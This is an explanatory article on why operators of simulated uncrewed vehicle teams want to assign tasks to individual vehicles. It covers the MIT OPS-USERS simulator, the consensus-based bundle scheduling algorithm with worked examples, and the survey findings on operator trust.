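# Why operators of automated vehicle teams want to assign tasks themselves

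## What is the difference between setting goals and assigning vehicles?

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles with no one on board. Typical missions are searching an area, tracking what moves in it and, in military versions, attacking targets. One person, the operator, can supervise several vehicles at once if software does most of the steering and planning. The operator sets the team's goals, and an automated scheduler decides which vehicle does which task and when. Some operators dislike this arrangement and want to decide for themselves which vehicle goes where.

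An operator in a simulated search mission sees that the southeastern corner of the map is still gray, which means a target may be there. A small helicopter is flying just north of the corner, and she wants it to turn south. She right-clicks on the corner and opens a menu where she can request a search, give it a priority and set a time window, but cannot choose which vehicle does it. She requests the search and approves a new schedule. A fixed-wing aircraft then crosses the whole map toward the corner while the helicopter flies on. This example is hypothetical, but the menu comes from a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that much of the research on this subject relies on. No other command available during a mission would have let her choose the helicopter either.

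### Four levels of command

This kind of work is called supervisory control. A person instructs an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, while the automation handles moment-to-moment control. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues expected the human role in future networks of uncrewed vehicles to consist of high-level decisions, such as how to allocate resources, which objects count as targets and whether to release a weapon.

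How much the operator has to specify varies widely between systems. At the lowest level, she flies the aircraft remotely with stick and rudder, as operators of older systems did, and decides every turn. One level up, she assigns a task to a particular vehicle by selecting an aircraft and clicking a place on the map, and the onboard software works out how to get there. Cummings and colleagues already called this point-and-click style routine in 2011 and noted that it no longer required a traditional pilot.

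On the next level the operator lists tasks for the team without assigning them to vehicles, as in the request to search the gray corner. The scheduler compares each task with the team's other work and picks a vehicle. On the highest level she sets priorities among goals, and the scheduler favors schedules that serve the goals she has marked. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, published by Clare, Cummings and colleagues in 2012, describes an experiment with such a control. The operators had a panel of five "plan priorities": area coverage, search and loiter tasks, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets, and fuel efficiency. An operator who marked fuel efficiency made the whole team travel more slowly and refuel less often, without giving orders to individual vehicles.

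Researchers call the upper two levels "goal-based", "task-based" or "task-level" control, often without separating them. Goal-level control covers both levels. The operator lists tasks or sets priorities, and the scheduler picks the vehicles. Vehicle-level control means ordering a particular vehicle to do a particular task, not steering it. The operator chooses the helicopter and can leave the flying to the software on board.

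When an operator only lists tasks, the automation's choice of vehicle is harder to check than how it flies the vehicle. An operator who clicks a place on the map can see at a glance whether the aircraft arrives there. But several vehicles might be able to do a task, and which of them should go depends on everything else the team still has to do.

### Why designers moved up the scale

Money was one reason. Clare and colleagues point out that uncrewed vehicles typically need several operators each, often more people than a comparable crewed vehicle. This raises the cost of training and operation and makes it hard to keep up with demand. In a 2005 roadmap, the U.S. Department of Defense set out the opposite ratio, with one operator for several aircraft. In *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*, a 2010 thesis that came out of the same experiment as the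 2012 article, Clare described the expected benefit for operators, who would have less need to control each vehicle by hand and could concentrate on goals and decisions.

Another reason for goal-level control was to reduce the demands on operators' attention. An operator who commands each vehicle has to track where it is, what it is doing and what it should do next, and this work grows with the size of the team. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier research which found that performance can drop markedly once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Setting goals instead was meant to keep operators below that limit and save their effort for decisions that require knowledge and judgment.

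The third consideration was speed of computation. If each of ten tasks could go to any of four vehicles, there would be 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to distribute them, not counting the order in which each vehicle takes its tasks. The scheduler in the MIT simulator produced a plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. Cummings and colleagues estimate that people need minutes or hours for allocation problems that automation can solve in seconds. In a mission with moving targets, a schedule that takes minutes to work out may be out of date by the time it is ready.

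These are good reasons to have a scheduler, but weaker reasons to rule out vehicle-level commands. Cummings and colleagues write that one operator "must" control a network of vehicles through tasks to do so effectively, but their experiment did not test this because no participant could command an individual vehicle. The same was true of the experiment by Clare and colleagues. Cummings and colleagues also analyzed the workload of the nine participants, out of 31, who replanned when the system prompted them. These participants were busy 44 percent of the time on average, not counting time spent watching the screen. Goal-level control may have kept the work manageable, but a team of four may also leave an operator enough time for a few vehicle-level decisions.

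The designers did not want the scheduler to run the mission alone. An algorithm can account only for quantities its designers identified in advance, which is why both papers call such software "brittle." The operator's job was to notice what the algorithm left out and redirect the team.

### The OPS-USERS simulator

The simulator is called OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), where "UxV" means an uncrewed vehicle of any type. Researchers at MIT and Aurora Flight Sciences worked on it with support from the U.S. Office of Naval Research. The experiments were simulations, but people have also used the same displays to control small real air and ground vehicles.

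Each operator had four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a helicopter, a boat and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The team had to find targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. In Clare and colleagues' version, every mission lasted 20 minutes and began with ten hidden targets, which were tanks or boats. Three were friendly, three were hostile and four were unknown. The targets moved slowly along fixed paths that the operator did not know. A simulated command center sent chat messages with intelligence about the unknown targets, questions about the state of the mission, requests to search particular quadrants and rules on when the operator was allowed to destroy targets.

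The 30 participants in that experiment were students and researchers aged 18 to 38, and only one had served in the military. The designers had kept the interface simple enough for a novice to become proficient in 45 minutes. Each participant then flew two missions. The experiment by Cummings and colleagues was shorter, with about half an hour of training and three ten-minute sessions. Nobody in either study had months of practice with the scheduler, so the participants' opinions of it are based on brief use.

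Some of the work belonged to the operator alone, some to the automation alone, and the rest to both.

| Part of the mission | Operator | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Could mark areas to search, with a priority and a time window | Planned search paths and chose the vehicles |
| Identifying a target | Judged it hostile, unknown or friendly and gave it a high, medium or low priority | Raised the alert and supplied the sensor information |
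| Tracking a target | Supervised, and could request a search if the team lost the target | Chose the vehicle and the time of each return visit |
| Destroying a hostile target | Approved every weapon launch | Kept the armed aircraft in position |
| Refueling | No part in it | Decided when each vehicle returned to base |
| Scheduling | Accepted, rejected or modified a proposed schedule | Computed the schedules |

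The operator and the software shared the searching because the software could neglect a remote corner of the map for a long time. It planned each vehicle's search path only a few waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. An operator who saw the whole map could mark that corner, and the scheduler would then send a vehicle there if it could fit the task in.

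The operator does not choose the vehicle in any row of the table. According to Clare and colleagues, operators "could never directly individually task a single vehicle". Their operators could, however, create loiter tasks, which directed the armed aircraft to circle at a chosen spot. Since the team had only one armed aircraft, such a task amounted to a request for a particular vehicle. In the version that Cummings and colleagues used, the operator also chose before the mission whether each vehicle should search or loiter when its schedule left spare time. Neither option would have let an operator send the helicopter south in the middle of a mission.

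The simulator also left out some ordinary reasons for preferring one vehicle over another. Its sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm, and the scheduler did not model uncertainty about a vehicle's health or capabilities. A real operator may know that one aircraft has an unreliable camera. Participants in these experiments had no such private knowledge, so when they disagreed with an assignment, they were judging it from the map and their training.

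### The schedule comparison screen and its "what if" query

Operators spent most of the mission using a map that showed vehicles, known targets and search tasks, with a timeline and the chat window beside it. A small graph compared the current plan's score with the scheduler's predicted score for a new one. When the scheduler found a plan better by a set margin, the replan button turned green and flashed, and a sound played. The margin was 5 percent in Clare and colleagues' experiment and 10 percent in Cummings and colleagues' experiment. Operators could press the button at any time.

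The button opened the schedule comparison tool. Three shapes side by side at the top of the screen represented the current schedule (gray), a working schedule that the operator could change (blue), and the scheduler's proposed schedule (green). The upper half of each shape was a grid that showed how much of the area the team would search. Below it, a ladder with three rungs showed what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule included. More color was meant to indicate a better schedule, so that an operator could compare the three without reading numbers.

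At first the working schedule was a copy of the proposed one. If a task was missing, the operator could make a "what if" query by dragging it into a large triangle in the middle of the screen. The scheduler tried to compute a new plan that included the task, and the blue shape changed to show the consequences, such as a smaller search area in return for one more high-priority task. If no such plan existed, the task popped back out of the triangle, which could happen because of a lack of time, a lack of fuel or a conflict with higher-priority tasks. The operator could repeat the query with other tasks before accepting the working or the proposed schedule, or canceling to keep the current one.

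The operator could query whether a task would fit into the plan, but not whether the helicopter could do it instead of the fixed-wing aircraft. The operator approved only the set of tasks, and a bidding algorithm running on the vehicles then distributed them. Two vehicles could later swap tasks without a new approval. Cummings and colleagues regarded this as an advantage because the team could react quickly to changes and keep working when the radio link to the operator failed.

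An operator who wanted the helicopter in the southeast therefore had to use the task list. She could request a search there, give it a high priority, drag it into the triangle and reject the result if she disliked it. A new search task made the algorithm reconsider how to distribute the work, but it might not give the helicopter the assignment she wanted. In the version with plan priorities, the request might also have no effect, because when area coverage was the priority, the vehicles followed their own search paths and ignored the search tasks that operators had created.

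Suppose the scheduler sends the fixed-wing aircraft to the corner again. The colored shapes summarize the area and priorities of the whole plan but don't compare the two aircraft, so the operator can't tell from them whether the scheduler made a mistake or the helicopter has a limitation the operator hasn't considered.

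## Why can a good schedule look wrong to the operator?

An operator watching a map mostly compares individual vehicles, so the closest one usually looks like the right one to send, whereas the scheduler compares schedules for the whole team. Sending a distant fixed-wing aircraft instead of a closer helicopter can be the best choice if the helicopter is low on fuel or has more valuable work nearby. The choice can still be poor, because schedulers work from an incomplete description of the mission and often use approximations to produce an answer in time.

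### How a scheduler compares schedules

Researchers treat the choice of which vehicle does which task as an optimization problem. A scheduler starts with a list of tasks, a list of vehicles and an objective function, which is a formula that scores every possible schedule. It also has constraints, which are conditions that a schedule must meet, such as vehicles returning before they run out of fuel. The scheduler looks for the highest-scoring schedule that meets every constraint.

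A paper on satellites, *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), sets out a common version of the problem. Each vehicle has an ordered list of tasks, called its path, and there is a limit on how many tasks a path can hold. The aim is to make the sum of the path scores as large as possible, with no task on more than one path:

maximize S₁(p₁) + S₂(p₂) + … + Sₙ(pₙ)

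Here pᵢ is the path of vehicle i and Sᵢ(pᵢ) is its score. The sum has no term for sending the nearest vehicle. Distance matters only through its effects, such as a late arrival that makes a task worth less. A late arrival may be acceptable if it frees another vehicle for a more valuable task.

The original objective function in OPS-USERS gave schedules a higher score for including more tasks. As Clare and colleagues explain, each task's weight, the number that determined how much it counted, depended on its priority. The function also favored short switching times, which the scheduler calculated from the vehicles' arrival times. With such a formula, a schedule that includes one more high-priority task can score higher than one in which every vehicle does the task closest to it.

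### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

OPS-USERS used the consensus-based bundle algorithm to find good schedules quickly. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced it as the general form of a simpler auction that gives each vehicle a single task. Each vehicle runs its own copy of the algorithm, bids for tasks and exchanges messages with its neighbors, without a central computer assigning the work.

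1. Each vehicle builds a list of tasks, called a bundle. It calculates how much each task would add to the score of its plan if it put the task at the best point in its route. This is the task's marginal gain. The vehicle adds the task with the largest gain, then recalculates the gains of the others with that task already in the plan, and so on.
2. The marginal gain becomes the vehicle's bid for the task.
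3. Neighboring vehicles exchange bids, and each keeps a record of the highest bid for every task and of the vehicle that made it.
4. If another vehicle has made a higher bid for a task, the vehicle releases that task together with every task it added to its list later. It then builds its list again from that point.

The vehicles repeat these steps until no assignment changes. The release rule looks wasteful because a vehicle may give up tasks on which no other vehicle has outbid it. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark of several such algorithms, explains the rule by noting that the gains from later tasks depend on the earlier tasks the vehicle keeps. When the vehicle loses an earlier task, its bids on the later ones are out of date.

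Each vehicle needs the others' bids, but not their locations or destinations, which Cummings and colleagues consider a practical advantage of the algorithm. This also makes a schedule harder to explain, because a bid combines fuel, distance and all the vehicle's other tasks into a single number. An operator cannot tell from the helicopter's low bid which of these made it low. The operator in OPS-USERS also did not see the actual bidding before she approved a plan. The score on her screen was based on how a centralized copy of the scheduler, run by the ground station, predicted the vehicles would bid.

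The algorithm always ends with no task assigned to two vehicles if the communication network connects all the vehicles and the scores show what *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) calls diminishing marginal gain. With diminishing marginal gain, a task does not become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has already taken on others. Choi and colleagues also showed that the assignments stay free of conflicts even when the vehicles have inconsistent information about the situation. The method remains in wide use, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of its field.

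### Why the nearer aircraft turns away

Here is a hypothetical example with two aircraft, A and B, and two tasks, T1 and T2. T1 is worth 100 points and T2 is worth 30, but both lose 5 percent of their remaining value with every minute that passes before an aircraft arrives. The score for a task is therefore its value × 0.95ᵗ, where t is the minute of arrival. T1 takes 5 minutes to carry out, T2 takes 3 and refueling takes 5. The flying times in minutes are:

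| From | To T1 | To T2 | To base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft B | 10 | 9 | Not needed |
| Base | 6 | 2 | – |
| T1 | – | 6 | 6 |

Aircraft A has fuel for 12 more minutes. B has plenty, and so would A after refueling.

B can reach the important task, T1, sooner than A, although A looks like the obvious choice on a map because it is only four minutes away. If fuel did not matter, sending A to T1 and B to T2 would score 81.5 and 18.9, or 100.4 in total. But A has fuel for only 12 minutes and would need 15 (4 to reach T1, 5 to carry it out and 6 to return to base). It has to refuel first, so it reaches T1 at minute 14 (3 + 5 + 6), when the task is worth 48.8 points. B can be there at minute 10, when the task is still worth 59.9.

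The algorithm arrives at the assignment in two rounds. Vehicle A puts T1 on its list first, because it would score 48.8 for T1 and 27.1 for T2. The best place to add T2 is before T1, on the way to base. A would then reach T1 at minute 18, and the score of its plan would rise from 48.8 to 66.8, so it bids the increase, 18.0, for T2. Vehicle B bids 59.9 for T1 and 10.2 for T2, which it could reach at minute 21 after finishing T1.

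When the aircraft exchange bids, B has outbid A on T1. A releases T1 and also T2, even though it had outbid B on T2. A had bid only 18.0 for T2 because doing T2 first would have delayed its arrival at T1. With T1 released, A raises its bid for T2 to 27.1, while B can still bid only 10.2. So B gets T1 and A gets T2, for a total of about 87 points.

The operator sees aircraft A, which is next to the important target T1, fly off toward the minor target T2, while B takes ten minutes to cross the map to T1. If she orders A to do T1 and the scheduler gives T2 to B, the total falls to 67.7 and A reaches T1 four minutes later than B would have. If her order also bypassed the fuel check, A would finish T1 with three minutes of fuel left and a six-minute flight back to base.

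Aircraft A's fuel is a hidden variable, meaning a quantity that affects the schedule but that the operator does not see or take into account. Fuel can be hidden in this sense even when it is displayed on the screen. An operator who reads "12 minutes" next to an aircraft four minutes from its target may well think the fuel is enough. To discover the problem, she has to add to those four minutes the time for the task and the flight back from T1, which is twice as long as the flight to base from A's current position.

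### What operators of OPS-USERS could overlook

Fuel worked in much the same way in the simulator. Cummings and colleagues treated refueling as a hard constraint, so the automation could not skip it for a higher score. A vehicle could also refuel early if this would let it complete more tasks over time. An operator might then see an aircraft with fuel to spare head for base just as a target appeared. Automating refueling saved the operator work, but it may also have given her less practice in judging how fuel affected the schedule.

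Targets that the team had already found could cause similar confusion. A vehicle observed a target for a while, left to do other work, and created a new tracking task for a later visit. The time of that visit depended on the vehicles' sensors and on how fast the target's position became uncertain, which depended on its last known velocity. So an aircraft could find a hostile tank and then fly away from it. Someone who did not know about the planned visit could easily take this for a mistake.

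Vehicles that were loitering or searching in their spare time could look idle on the map or seem to be going in the wrong direction. A searching vehicle received no reward for observing a place on another vehicle's planned path. If the boat was due to pass the gray corner in a few minutes, the helicopter near that corner got no reward for going there. The operator would have to know the boat's route to understand why the helicopter stayed away.

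These assignments may all be correct, but the reason for each is somewhere the operator isn't looking. Some participants wrote about assignments that seemed odd to them, and their comments are consistent with this explanation.

### An override is an added constraint

The operator's override lost points in the two-aircraft example, and if the scheduler is optimal, no choice of numbers would let an override gain any. An override is a decision by the operator that replaces an assignment the scheduler made. Let F be the set of all schedules that satisfy the constraints, and let f(s) be the score of a schedule s. An optimal scheduler finds a schedule s\* in F for which f(s\*) is at least as high as the score of any other schedule in F. When the operator orders A to do T1, she restricts the choice to F′, the set of schedules in F in which A does T1. Because F′ is part of F, its best schedule cannot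 score higher than s\*. The two scores are equal only if s\* already complied with her order or if a schedule in F′ tied with it.

This holds for any number of vehicles, any objective function and any level of operator skill. If researchers in an experiment measure overrides with an optimal scheduler's own score, the overrides can't score better than the original schedule, even when the operators had good reasons for them.

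In an experiment by Forest and coworkers, which Clare and colleagues summarize, six participants planned missions for several aircraft with the help of an algorithm. Some interfaces let them change the weights of five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. They were told to aim for high target value and short mission time. By these two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let them change the weights. But the participants said afterward that they had also considered other things and had decided for themselves how much risk to accept, so a lower score on the two measures does not show that a plan was worse overall. With six participants, the result is only suggestive.

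The argument covers orders that add a constraint, but an operator can also remove one. Suppose she knows of a landing strip three minutes from T1 that is missing from the scheduler's map. Aircraft A could fly to T1, carry out the task and land at the strip in exactly 12 minutes, so her original plan would be worth 100.4 points after all. She would be right to cancel the scheduler's plan, although few people would want to fly with no reserve. Clare and colleagues describe a real scheduler that allows this kind of judgment, which Howe and coworkers developed for the U.S. Air Force's satellite control network. It recommended plans even when no plan could meet all the constraints, and the user decided which violations were acceptable.

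An order to use a particular vehicle can therefore improve on the schedule only if the scheduler's description of the mission is wrong or incomplete, or if the algorithm failed to find the best schedule, both of which happen.

### When the score leaves something out

Go back to aircraft A and B, and suppose that B's camera works only half the time. The scheduler does not model this, but the operator knows about it. Whenever B carries out a task, the expected value is then half of what the scheduler calculates. There are six ways to complete both tasks, if A refuels only when it must:

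| Schedule | Scheduler's score | Expected value with B's faulty camera |
|---|---|---|
| B does T1, A does T2 | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| B does T1, then T2 | 70.1 | 35.0 |
| A refuels and does T1, B does T2 | 67.7 | 58.2 |
| A does T2, refuels, then does T1 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| B does T2, then T1 | 58.6 | 29.3 |
| A refuels, does T1, then T2 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

The scheduler still proposes the plan in the top row, but its actual value is now 57.0. Giving both tasks to A is worth 66.8, so an operator who takes B off the job improves the mission by almost ten points. On a screen that shows the scheduler's scores, her decision would look like a loss of about twenty points.

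Knowing about the camera does not guarantee that she will find the best plan. Swapping the two assignments, which looks right on the map, gains only about one point. Giving both tasks to A is better because A can do T2 on its way to base. If B's camera works more than about 66 percent of the time, the scheduler's original plan is still the best of the six. An operator who has heard only that the camera is unreliable could easily replace that plan with a worse one.

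OPS-USERS, which did not model vehicle health either, had a similar gap in its search map. The software divided the map into cells and gave each a probability of containing an undiscovered target. After a vehicle looked at a cell, the software multiplied this probability by 1 − f, where f was the share of the cell the vehicle had observed, so a complete look reduced it to zero. This was correct in the simulator because the sensors never missed anything. With a camera that misses half the targets, a cell that started with a 20 percent chance of containing one would still have a chance of about 11 percent after a complete look, but the operator would see it as clear.

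Later versions of the algorithm close some of these gaps. *Decentralized Planning for Complex Missions with Dynamic Communication Constraints* (Ponda, Redding and colleagues) added fuel costs, time windows for tasks and differences in what the vehicles can do. *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams* (Ponda, 2012) developed versions that plan with uncertain quantities. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) used outdoor flight tests to study how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affect a scheduling system with a human operator.

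Each of these extensions handles only something that a designer thought of, so the software remains brittle. It keeps producing equally precise schedules when the designers' quantities and weights no longer fit the mission. In the two-aircraft example, the loss of 5 percent per minute makes sense for a moving target. But if T1 is a bridge that will be there in an hour, all six schedules are worth 130 points when both cameras work. The scheduler would still send B across the map to save four minutes, although an operator who preferred to keep B where it was would lose no points.

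Howe and coworkers thought it would be difficult for designers to write down everything that matters to the operator. People probably do not evaluate a plan by adding up fixed amounts for each of its qualities, and some of the information they use never reaches the algorithm. This is consistent with a study by Hanson and coworkers, which Clare and colleagues also cite, in which operators who planned routes with an algorithm tended to think more about overall goals and tactics than about numbers to optimize.

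People also often settle for a plan that is good enough, while a scheduler keeps looking for a better one. Cummings and colleagues note that a scheduler ranks one schedule above another even if its score is only 1 percent higher. An operator may consider the two equally good. If the vehicles trade tasks to gain that 1 percent, the operator has to work out the new arrangement for almost no benefit. The scores are also rarely accurate to 1 percent. The simulator's search map, for example, relied on target speeds that someone had estimated before the mission.

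### When the algorithm misses the best schedule

A schedule can be poor even when the objective function is complete. The consensus-based bundle algorithm is greedy, so each vehicle takes the task with the largest immediate gain without checking whether a smaller gain now would allow a better plan for the team. This makes the algorithm fast, but it does not guarantee the best schedule.

In another hypothetical case, a helicopter can visit a coastal site for 10 points or an inland site for 9, but it has fuel for only one. An uncrewed boat can visit the coastal site for 9 points and can't go inland. The helicopter outbids the boat for the coastal site, 10 to 9. The boat then has nothing to do, the inland site goes unvisited, and the team scores 10 points. If the helicopter had gone inland and the boat to the coast, the team would have scored 18. An operator who complained about this schedule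 would be right by the scheduler's own formula, and she could see on the map that the boat was idle next to a site it could have visited.

Choi and colleagues proved a limit to how far their algorithms can fall short of the best schedule. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still gives this worst-case guarantee as at least 50 percent of the best possible total. The reason is easiest to see when each vehicle can take only one task. Each assignment uses up one vehicle and one task. In the best schedule, that vehicle might have done something else and another vehicle might have done that task. Neither alternative can be worth more than the assignment the algorithm made, because otherwise the algorithm would have chosen it. Each assignment can therefore rule out alternatives worth at most twice its own value. In the helicopter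 example, the team gets 10 of 18 points, or 56 percent, and the share would approach 50 percent if the helicopter's bid for the coast were only just above 9.

A worst case is a poor guide to a typical mission, and the paper on satellites describes the algorithm's solutions as near optimal. In the two-aircraft example, the algorithm found the best of the six schedules. Other methods offer stronger guarantees. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets* cites one that achieves at least 63 percent of the optimal value if additional tasks add diminishing but never negative value.

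The guarantee assumes that each path's score doesn't depend on what the other vehicles do, but in many missions it does. A strike by the armed aircraft, for instance, may be worthless unless another vehicle has tracked the target. *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions* (Whitten, 2010) extended the algorithm to tasks that depend on each other, either because one is valuable only if the team also does the other or because their timing matters. In a simulated mission, the extended version scored up to three times as high as the original, so an operator using the original would have had good reason to object to its schedule.

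Whitten also compared the short-range search planning of OPS-USERS with a method that used more information and planned further ahead. The longer-range method found more targets, so operators had some reason to object when the schedule neglected a corner of the map.

More recent work reports further weaknesses in the algorithm. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* identifies tasks that appear or change mid-mission as a main difficulty. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* cites evidence that the algorithm's usual scoring does not suit teams that aim to keep a total low, such as the combined distance their vehicles travel.

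Experiments that measure the results of intervention are needed to show how often an operator can spot and correct such failures. The tools in OPS-USERS would not always have helped her. In the case of the idle boat, she could have made a "what if" query about the inland site. But the ground station answered such queries with a version of the same scheduler, so the site could have come back as impossible even though a schedule with both sites existed.

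## How many operators ask for vehicle-level control, and do they distrust the schedule?

In two MIT experiments with OPS-USERS, 53 percent and 35 percent of participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to certain tasks by hand because they disagreed with the scheduler's choice. The 53 percent figure comes from Clare's 2010 thesis. The 2012 article by Clare and colleagues describes the same 30 people, so it is not a separate sample. The 35 percent figure comes from a later experiment with 48 participants, reported in Clare (2013), *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*. In both experiments, participants flew two 20-minute missions and could not give orders to an individual vehicle.

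| | 2010 thesis | 2013 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 48 |
| Wanted to assign vehicles themselves | 16 (53%) | 17 (35%) |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 36–70% | 23–50% |
| Called the scheduler fast enough | 26 (87%) | 31 (65%) |
| Had military experience | 1 | 5 |

Clare gives the results from the comments as percentages, and the head counts are calculated from those. The confidence intervals give the range of underlying rates compatible with each result, assuming the participants were a random sample of possible operators. The intervals are wide because the groups are small, and they overlap. If the wish were equally common in both populations, a gap of 18 points or more would still occur about one time in eight (p ≈ 0.12). The two figures therefore don't show that demand fell between 2010 and 2013. The later participants also weren't happier with the scheduler in general,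 since fewer of them thought it was fast enough.

The participants were not really a random sample, since almost all of those in 2010 were students. Professional operators might ask for vehicle-level control more or less often, and the intervals do not account for that uncertainty.

### What an unprompted comment can show

After each mission in the 2010 experiment, participants rated their confidence, their performance, how busy they had felt and how satisfied they were with the scheduler's plans. After the second mission, they also answered open questions about what they liked or disliked about the interface, whether they understood the changing rules of engagement and the plan priorities, and whether the scheduler was fast enough. They could also add other comments. None of the questions mentioned assigning vehicles.

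More than half of the participants brought up assigning vehicles themselves, although Clare had not asked them directly whether they would like to. This is good evidence that the wish is real and common among people who have used this simulator, because some people might have said yes to a direct question without ever having missed the option.

Some participants who didn't mention vehicle-level control may have been content with the scheduler, while others may have wanted that control but written about something else. The 53 percent is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to the share who would have said yes if asked directly. But a question about likes and dislikes also invites small complaints, and the count doesn't distinguish them from serious objections.

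Some participants asked for very little in their comments. One in 2013 wanted "at times" to assign a vehicle to a search task directly. Another wrote, "Disliked that I could not assign tasks directly to a UV", and also wanted to make a vehicle carry out a task immediately. Neither asked to work without the scheduler.

The comments also can't show how often people would use vehicle-level control if they had it. An operator might welcome the option but find that choosing vehicles takes too much attention, or might be satisfied with using it twice in a mission.

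How much people use an option can also depend on the software's settings. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 participants a dial to set how often the simulator prompted them to look at a new schedule. Each participant flew three 15-minute sessions, with prompts initially every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off.

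All but two participants changed the interval in at least one session, but the intervals they chose stayed close to the starting values. Averaged over a session, the median interval was 30 seconds in sessions that started at 30, 45 seconds in those that started at 45, and 93 seconds in those that started at 120. If participants had held firm preferences, these medians should have been much closer together. Use of a vehicle-assignment command could also depend on the starting setup, for example on whether the command was in the main menu or off by default.

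### What participants complained about

Some comments from 2010 went beyond the choice of vehicle. One participant wrote, "I feel like a lot is hidden from me", and described having to "trick" the scheduler into doing things. Another could not understand why the scheduler left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. A third called it fast but said its plans were not optimal.

When a vehicle's path looked wrong, one participant in 2013 placed search tasks on the map to pull the path in another direction, which did not always work. The participant was trying to control a vehicle with commands meant for setting goals. This is stronger evidence of a wish for vehicle-level control than a questionnaire remark, because the participant spent time on it during a mission. Clare does not say how many others did the same.

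Both theses mention that the same complaint came up in an earlier experiment, which Clare, Hart and Cummings presented at a conference in 2010. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) is a journal article on that experiment. According to Clare's summary, about 35 percent of the participants were frustrated with the scheduler, and some did not always understand what it was doing. One wrote that it was "not very smart" and did not share the participant's priorities. Another described a clash between what they wanted the aircraft to do and the algorithm's decisions.

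This 35 percent happens to match the 2013 figure, but it measures frustration with the scheduler, which is broader than a wish to assign vehicles. Clare's summary does not include a separate number for that wish.

The complaint appeared in three experiments, but all three came from one laboratory and used one simulator. Some people may have taken part more than once, since 16 of the 29 participants in the experiment with the dial had already been in an earlier study with OPS-USERS. The repeated complaint shows that the first group was not unusual, but operators of other systems may not feel the same way.

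### Trust fell more often than it rose

In the 2013 experiment, Clare asked participants whether their trust in the scheduler had increased or decreased over time. Twenty of the 48 (42 percent) wrote that it had decreased, and eight (17 percent) that it had increased. Another eight reported no change, ten (21 percent) reported both increases and decreases, and two did not answer. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur less than 4 percent of the time, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

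At the end of the experiment, after two missions, participants filled out a 12-question survey that measured both trust and distrust. Scores could range from −28 to 44, with a midpoint of 8. Clare reports separate averages for participants with and without military experience, which combine to about 13 for the whole group. Even if trust had fallen during the experiment, the typical participant still trusted the scheduler somewhat more than they distrusted it.

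Part of the decline may have been a correction of high expectations. Participants also rated their trust during the missions, and the 18 who played computer or video games at least once a week started with higher ratings than the others, then came down to the same level. Among the other 30, Clare identified a group of 15 whose trust started high and fell, and a group of four whose trust started low and stayed low. Before the missions, he had tried to raise or lower some participants' trust, but the changes they reported afterward did not differ by treatment.

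Participants' comments suggest why their trust rose or fell. Some lost trust when the scheduler failed to assign a task or seemed to favor low-priority tasks over important ones. One participant lost trust with every unexpected path. Someone who judged the schedule this way would have lost trust in the two-aircraft example, even though the scheduler made the best available choice. Other participants gained trust when the scheduler completed tasks on time or as they became more comfortable with it.

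Seventeen participants asked for vehicle-level control and 20 lost trust, but we can't tell from these totals whether they were the same people. The two groups could overlap almost entirely or have no members in common. An operator may trust the scheduler with most assignments and still want to make an occasional exception, and someone who distrusts it may have no interest in assigning vehicles.

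Participants could also be frustrated without trusting the scheduler less. In a 2013 experiment, a graph compared the team's search coverage with a line that supposedly showed how well earlier operators had done. Half of the participants saw a high line and half saw a low one. In the high-line group, 79 percent wrote about pressure or frustration, compared with 13 percent in the low-line group. One participant complained that performance depended mostly on the scheduler and was largely out of their control.

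Yet the two groups' ratings of trust in the scheduler did not differ significantly, although participants with the high line were 30 percent less confident in their own performance. Clare notes that the trust ratings may have been too coarse to detect a change. Still, an angry comment about the scheduler is weak evidence that the participant who made it had stopped trusting the scheduler.

### Participants with military experience

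The five current or former military participants had an average trust score of 0.8, compared with 14.3 for the other 43. The gap is large, almost a fifth of the whole scale, and military personnel are the kind of people who would use a system like OPS-USERS. But one person answering differently can greatly change an average of five. When Clare compared the two groups with a rank-based test, the difference was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.085).

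He also reports a regression in which military experience predicted lower trust (correlation −0.31, p = 0.002), but the rank-based test is safer to use, although its result looks much less convincing. In a group of 48 people, a correlation of −0.31 would give a p-value of about 0.03. A value of 0.002 fits 96 observations, which suggests that the analysis counted each participant's single survey twice, once for each mission. The regression's predictors were also chosen from several personal characteristics, which makes a chance finding more likely.

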